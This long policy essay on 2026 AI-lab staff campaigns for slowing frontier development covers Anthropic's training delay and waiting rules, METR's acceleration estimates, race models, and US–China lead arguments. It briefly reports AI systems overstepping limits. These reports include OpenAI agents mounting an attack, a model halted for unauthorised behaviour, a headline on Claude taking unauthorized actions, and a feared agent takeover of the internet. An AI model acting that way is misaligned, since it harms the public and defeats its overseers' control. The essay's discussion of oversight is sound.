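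Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as careful. This is a commercial form of the security dilemma. If two developers each trust only themselves, each has a reason to hurry, and by hurrying each confirms the other's fears.

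Coxon's departure could do little to slow Anthropic, but it changed what his colleagues were willing to say in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind also spoke out that week.

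Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July letter, so the resignation did not change their views. According to The Irish Times, an Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public." Unlike Joseph Rotblat at Los Alamos, Coxon could publish his reasons within minutes, while the people who agreed with him still worked at the company and could confirm what he said.

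On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. She encouraged people who were thinking of leaving to also consider "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition's stated aim was to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". This was more modest than a joint promise to resign, which would have given members the kind of leverage the Sea Lords had in 1909.

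Other employees directly urged their executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had safety standards that were widely recognised.

### Amodei's September essay

The July letter had asked for the means to slow down in future. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. His second was the attack by OpenAI's agents. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those,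 could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

Amodei also said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not act on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. Current models show both how alignment works and how it fails. He thought even one or two more years, if researchers spent them well, could greatly reduce the danger.

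His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with "employee-like access" who check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

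Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the call within days, and Altman also supported embedded evaluators. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump opposed it. But the executives who backed it had endorsed a slowdown that everyone would join, which requires nothing of a company until the others join. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

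### The autumn and the training delay

On 28 September OpenAI stopped the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Within days OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had campaigned for limits.

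The staff's fears grew as the models improved. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release the most powerful models they had built. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several said that executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

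One proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would not slow the race, because developers use their unreleased models to build the next ones. It might even make the race harder to see. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

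Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. The company was also withholding some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improved.

### Did the staff cause these concessions?

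Anthropic took some steps too early for the public campaign to have caused them. Fortune (2026) reported that the company began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the letter. By September it had also given pretraining researchers security work and paused development of new product features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

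The reported fears of 24 November cannot explain the training delay either. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale. The prospectus said the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. The letter and Coxon's resignation appear to have come before that decision, though "recently" doesn't give an exact date.

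| Step | Date | Reason to credit the staff | Other likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves engineers to security | From April | None in public, since it preceded the letter | Models' growing skill at hacking |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | By 1 September | It followed the letter | Break-ins that both companies were investigating |
| Anthropic promises embedded evaluators | 12 September | It came four days after Coxon resigned | Amodei's existing views, and earlier work with outside evaluators |
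| OpenAI stops the GPT-6.1 Astra rollout | 28 September | Its researchers had raised the concerns | The model's own behaviour in tests |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | By 26 October | It followed the letter and the resignation | Fear that someone would steal the weights |

The staff's influence is clearest in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, though the campaign was not really the cause. Researchers complained about one model's behaviour, and managers could act on that without deciding how fast the whole industry should move. Managers can raise many more objections to a general demand to slow down.

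The executives were also moving toward support for coordination before their staff went public. In June Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable, and that measures such as transparency laws were not enough. Anthropic argued in research published the same month that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Hassabis had called for an international standards body before the letter appeared. On the day the letter was published, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". These executives would probably have called for some kind of coordination even without the letter.

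Amodei hardened his position between July and September, when staff were pressing him most. But he was also learning about the OpenAI attack and watching his own company's progress accelerate, and those are the reasons he gave. Executives rarely admit to yielding to pressure, so his silence about it is only weak evidence that it had no effect. A draft of the essay from before 8 September would help settle whether Coxon's resignation changed it.

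Another difficulty is that Anthropic hired its staff, and many of them joined, because of a shared concern about AI. If the chief executive and the researchers both worry about losing control of AI, they may reach the same conclusion without either persuading the other. The same problem arises with presidents and the advisers they appoint.

Regulation gave the companies another motive. In the two months before the letter, the Trump administration, acting with few published rules, had made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that expects officials to interfere anyway may prefer predictable limits that also bind its competitors.

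The share sales could have either helped or hurt the campaign. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June and began trading on 19 November, having raised a record $81 billion. Investors usually dislike delays, and the prospectus warned them that safety measures could cost the company revenue and slow its progress compared with competitors. But public resignations by researchers just before a listing would hurt a company that sells itself as the careful developer. The staff may therefore have had more influence that autumn than in an ordinary year.

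Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy shares, so the essay does not account for the whole rise. But investors do not seem to have regarded the six-week delay as a serious loss.

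The staff did not win their one truly dissenting demand, a pause in development until safeguards were ready. In the second essay, Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and no company stopped training frontier models. The staff got the measures that their executives already partly favoured, perhaps sooner and in a stronger form than they would have without the campaign.

### Did development slow down?

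The best outside evidence on the pace of development comes from METR, the nonprofit that had also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

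The estimate is based largely on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' progress in one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

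METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

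These numbers show that escalation was under way, but they are a blunt test of the campaign, because ten of the twelve months had passed before September. Suppose that Anthropic had worked at 1.9 times the old rate for ten months and had then dropped all the way back to the old rate for two. The average for the year would be

(10 × 1.9 + 2 × 1.0) / 12 = 1.75

which is well within METR's margin of error. A real slowdown that autumn could have escaped notice.

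The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic was so still finishing new models at a steady rate while its chief executive called for restraint. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next 12 months, though its view had changed during the work and it was not confident.

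A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), supports the staff's sense of urgency. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July, two weeks before the letter appeared, posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The training delay came after METR's assessment, so the estimate cannot measure its effect.

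### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July letter by pointing out that some of the signers run the companies and "could just stop." The usual reply is that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. Anthropic made this argument in a policy it adopted in February 2026, writing that if one developer paused while the others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Futurism).

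That argument is strong against a long pause by one company, but much weaker against a short one. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. It still raised $81 billion afterwards. He also chose to give up six weeks, a delay he calls "very substantial" given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A leading company can evidently exercise some restraint without waiting for an agreement. It is less clear whether it could withstand a delay of the one or two years that Amodei thought would make a large difference, and the signers' case for coordination is much stronger there.

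Competition law makes that coordination difficult. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint decision to delay new models could look like such an agreement. A company can legally delay its own model or ask the government to impose a delay on everyone, which helps explain why the staff wrote to Washington and why Anthropic acted alone. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

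The companies' fears of antitrust liability were realistic. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing safety methods, but it would be a weak basis for an agreement to stop training for a year.

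### Whom would a slowdown help?

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that would keep out newer competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit itself. Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere in their concern and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology.

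In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he writes, though he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to put off the share sale. Karpf still thinks that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Mandatory tests, resident evaluators and waiting periods cost a rich company a small part of its budget, while a company trying to catch up would pay much the same with far less money.

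In his second essay Amodei addressed some of this. He wanted the law to apply only to developers at or near the frontier, let states pass stricter rules, and leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. But in October Politico had published a weaker draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under that draft, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, but two days after Politico published it, an Anthropic employee said the company would revise that part. Until Anthropic backs a particular text, the public proposals therefore don't reliably show what it will accept.

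The ordinary signers of the July letter had less to gain from keeping competitors out, though many presumably own shares. They also asked for tools that would restrain their own employers, and some have since called for a pause that would cost those employers a lot of money.

### Can outsiders check?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for its next model or will see when pretraining starts. Tech Trenches raises this objection and adds that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to proceed. The prospectus partly answers the objection, since a false statement to investors would expose Anthropic to lawsuits. This makes it credible that there is a delay, but not that the delay is as long as stated or that the company would otherwise have been ready in November.

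The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and which as capabilities work. The two often overlap. For example, a better method for making a model follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the voluntary one.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, and OpenAI has promised to admit them as well. They could see training schedules and records of who used a new model and for what. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the commitment but finds that neither company has given evaluators an employee's full access, because both have designs to protect. Karpf doubts that evaluators can be independent without the force of law. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but the government places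 those supervisors in banks. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and who could earn several times as much by joining it, have reasons to judge it leniently.

METR's work at Anthropic gives some evidence on both sides, although it was separate from the embedded evaluator programme. METR accepted no payment and published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown. It also said that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

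Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions made the report harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that describing exactly what drives the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He has a point, because publishing evidence of a race can speed it up. A government inspector could read such evidence without publishing it, but a volunteer can do so only on the company's terms.

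### The bills before Congress

The campaign quickly found allies in Congress. Representative Ro Khanna called Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed "a wake-up call", and senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley wanted investigations. After the report of 24 November, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

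None of this had produced a law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would allow the government to block individual models it considers dangerous, but would set no binding safety standards for developers in general. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but would do little about models they build and use only internally. Sanders and Casar had also introduced a separate bill in September to ban superintelligent AI.

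The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the staff asked for. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, which would meet Karpf's objection, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A legal limit would also remove the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other. But the act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In September Amodei had said that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Even if Congress had passed the act that December, most of its measures would have started well after that.

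## How much time a concession buys while rivals continue

Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, but this delays dangerous AI by less than that, because the company's researchers are still running smaller experiments, its existing models are still helping them, and its competitors have not stopped. When several companies are nearly level, the competitors alone can cancel most of a delay. If the leader is one week ahead and pauses for four weeks, a competitor reaches dangerous AI first, only one week later than the leader would have.

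### One careful team among several

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can go faster by skimping on safety. The model describes how carefully each side builds, rather than how much it builds, which is what Richardson's equations describe.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, the teams differ little in capability, so taking fewer precautions can decide the race.

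Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all of them start at the same s and one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to that team than losing to a rival, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

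s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. The table uses the paper's formulas, with µ = 1, to show how likely the race is to end in disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
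| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safer with less enmity and fewer teams. More surprisingly, it is safest in every row when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. This is awkward for campaigners who want outside evaluators to publish their findings, because a report on how capable a company's unreleased models are could push its rivals to take more risks. A report on how careful the company is being might reassure them, but the model does not cover such information.

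The paper assumes that every team does what suits it best. Staff might persuade one team to be more careful than that, and the same equations show what would follow. With two teams and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.5. If one raises its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 32, and the total risk becomes

0.32 × 0.3 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 44%

instead of 50. With five teams, each starts at s = 0.2. If one of them raises its safety by the same amount, its chance of winning drops from 20 per cent to under 7, and the total risk only falls from 80 per cent to 79. Most of the time, the careful team has just taken itself out of the race.

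The concession reduces risk more if the rival knows about it and believes it. In the two-team case, the rival then does best by raising its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.62, because it can take more precautions and still probably win. This lowers the total risk to 34 per cent, and the rival's response accounts for more than half of the reduction.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

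### What a waiting period buys

The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model has a finish line but no timescale, so the model cannot be used to estimate how long a delay a concession causes. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, has a model that can be used to estimate this. It simulates how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues use two milestones to forecast AI progress. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is so good at research that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work and could automate nearly every white-collar job. In November, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast that the first milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately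 slowed development.

A day after Anthropic announced its concessions, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this figure slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers keep finding improvements during the six weeks and can use them when the run begins.

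Amodei also expects smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He and Lifland may both be right, because Anthropic's next model could be several weeks late while the dangerous model, perhaps a few models later, is hardly delayed.

The 14-day rule causes a longer delay because it applies to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on a later milestone, artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table compares its results with Lifland's medians.

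| Wait before a new model may help with research | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

The delays grow from left to right because each late model slows work on the next one, making it later still. But research continues during the wait with the best model already in use.

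A rough calculation shows why the older model matters so much. Suppose AI is speeding up research so fast that the pace doubles every 90 days. Researchers who always use models that are 14 days old then work at

2^(−14/90) = 90%

of full speed, and 200 days' work takes them about 23 days longer. If the models are 60 days old, the speed falls to 63 per cent and the same work takes about 117 days longer. If the pace doubles only every 180 days, a 14-day wait costs about 5 per cent of speed instead of 10. A waiting period therefore slows research most when progress is fastest, which is also when its supporters most want a brake.

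The mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control and that nothing happens during each 14-day wait, which gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant this estimate to be generous and still found the delay pitifully small. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of his because work continues during the waits in their simulation.

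Even 126 days is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger. The figure is also optimistic for a real rule, because Lifland's estimates for the 60 to 90 day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's own rule covers only models that advance the frontier. A company that could use a series of slightly better versions without waiting would lose much less time.

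In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, AI researcher annawang (2026) proposes a waiting period that would close part of that gap. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model, and could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. She would allow the developer to keep training the model in the meantime, partly because a ban would let unused improvements pile up and partly because it would lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

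### How far to trust the estimates

Lifland describes his figures as medians of very wide distributions. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same underlying model as his, so they aren't independent support, and an error in the model would affect both.

The model's forecast depends heavily on how fast AI gets better at judging whether research has real value or only scores well on a test. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) altered the model so that this judgement improves only slowly, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI then arrives in February 2029. It arrives in June 2027 if AI's judgement improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes. This 20-month difference is about four times the largest delay in the table.

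Slower progress would give people more time, but it would also make a waiting period less effective, because relying on an older AI model would be less of a penalty if it were nearly as good as the new one. The ranking of the concessions is more reliable than the estimated number of days each one buys. Postponing one training run buys less time than a permanent waiting period in this model because researchers can work around a single postponement.

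### Would Chinese developers catch up?

Most American objections to slowing down are about China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". On that view, a company that gives up six months gives up most or all of the lead.

According to a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, judging by public release dates. The author would add two months because American companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. But the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers seem to make up the difference by following the Americans closely.

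Chinese companies benefit from American progress partly through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation is worth about 6.5 months to China. ChinaTalk prefers "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream, because followers also copy published techniques, buy training data cheaply a few months after the leaders, and sometimes steal secrets. If American companies slow down, followers get less of this help.

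ChinaTalk's analysis covers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, American companies keep building models but wait longer to release them. An extra six-month wait would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might stay the same or even widen. But capabilities inside the American companies would grow just as fast. In the second, the United States limits the computing power or AI assistance that companies can use for research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up much of the lead, but not all of it.

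As a rough estimate, if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of American computing power shortens the lead by about 3 months, because 16 is four doublings. Cutting research computing to a quarter would halve the underlying lead to about 6.5 months. If followers still recovered half of that, the United States would keep a visible lead of a little over 3 months, which is uncomfortably small.

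ChinaTalk answers the objection that Chinese engineers may simply be more efficient by arguing that American developers can run more experiments and that Chinese inventions spread to them too. A harder problem is that distillation may already be in decline. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, Chinese developers will fall behind anyway, but an American slowdown will set them back less. It may not last, because grey-market resellers still offer access to Claude. Companies also find it harder to hide the code a model writes than its reasoning, and Chinese models seem to have gained most from following American ones in coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

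My rough check also relies on past trends, from before AI did much of the research. In the AI Futures Project's model, which includes the feedback from AI speeding up AI research, a cut of about this size delays American developers by roughly a year, nearly all of the 13 months. But Chinese developers would go through the same feedback with far less computing power, so their progress might speed up later and by less. Nobody has good data on which effect is larger.

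Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more confident. He puts the overall American advantage in computing power at nine to one, and thinks it matters more than a few months' lead in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The American company could therefore give up part of its lead for safety and regain it later. He adds that OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might lose it little time.

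Parrack acknowledges that China might pool its computing power while American companies stay separate. Four Chinese developers of the size he describes would together have slightly more computing power than one leading American company. His argument also depends on export controls continuing to work for as long as the slowdown lasted.

### Slow down at home, pause for a deal, or keep the lead

Amodei wants to slow down by less than the American lead, so he wants to keep that lead as large as possible. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that what feels safe depends more on fear of China than on any measurement. If she is right, the US may never slow down, even with a bigger lead, just as better intelligence in 1961 did not shrink the Minuteman programme.

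The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan is too small for the problem. Lifland expects that making the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, much longer than any American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The group's July 2026 proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

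A long pause could be dangerous if it ended badly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the 2040 plan would halt improvements in software from about 2030 while computing power kept growing. By 2033 there would be 100 times as much. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an AI takeoff about five times faster, so if the deal collapsed that year the takeoff would be

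5 × 5 = 25

times faster. A year's warning would shrink to about two weeks. A plan that also limited the growth of computing power would avoid much of this, but it would cost the companies more.

Others would rather protect the lead than give up part of it to slow down. Anthropic itself has argued that democracies must lead in AI rather than authoritarian regimes. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its harms. They want the government to extend the lead over China and develop ways to verify an agreement, so that it can act if automated research proves dangerous. Their caution is reasonable if the danger is several years off, but there is little time left to prepare if the forecasts for 2027 are right.

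These disputes are partly about how much time safety research needs. People who think a year would be enough can hope that the United States could slow down for that long without falling behind China, while those who think it will take ten years need China to agree to slow down too, however small the chance of that.

### Should one company stop alone?

In the autumn of 2026 the same disagreement arose over what individual companies and their staff should do. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He supports a global pause, but without one he would rather the more careful companies stay ahead, build powerful AI early and use their lead to make it safe before less careful rivals catch up.

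Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that in practice this is the same plan as the openly nationalist one, since both sides believe they are the good guys and must therefore get there first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argued that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Häggström agreed and thought a company in that position should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

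The *Precipice* model supports Alexander when there are many teams, because one team dropping out barely changes the risk. But the model leaves out how one team's stopping might change what the others believe. Jacob Coxon's resignation, for instance, prompted several colleagues to speak publicly. Alexander's plan also requires the leader to use its lead for safety later, when it will have the same commercial reasons to continue as it has now.

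*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a less drastic version, in which one company stops its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research, and moves the staff to safety work and products. It would start again if the others did not follow. This limits what the company can lose, while giving its rivals something to respond to that requires more sacrifice than an essay. Irving concedes that the condition is hard to apply. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

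### What staff could ask for

Staff who want to gain time would get more from limits on research than from later release dates or a postponed training run. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest capping the share of computing power that a company uses to make models more capable. Their example company uses 64 per cent for this and 19 per cent to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the takeoff by a year, about three times the delay from Gould and Bostock's 60-day wait. The company could keep earning money by using the freed computing power to serve customers.

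*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests a much longer wait, in which companies would do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic would also rather restrict the internal use of new models than reallocate computing power. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that caps on research computing power are about as good as such waits or slightly better, and that a combination would be best. A cap slows research immediately, while a wait has more effect later, when models contribute more to the research.

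Either limit would gain far more time if it bound every leading developer, but it would also have to be hard to evade. Staff are unusually well placed to help prevent evasion. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every computing job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals after an independent audit. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers, and legal protection for them, might suffice to check the figures if penalties were harsh enough.

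Employees at one company could ask for such an audit without waiting for Congress or competitors to act. They could also ask their employer to write a cap into its published safety framework, so that SB 53 would protect anyone who reported a breach.
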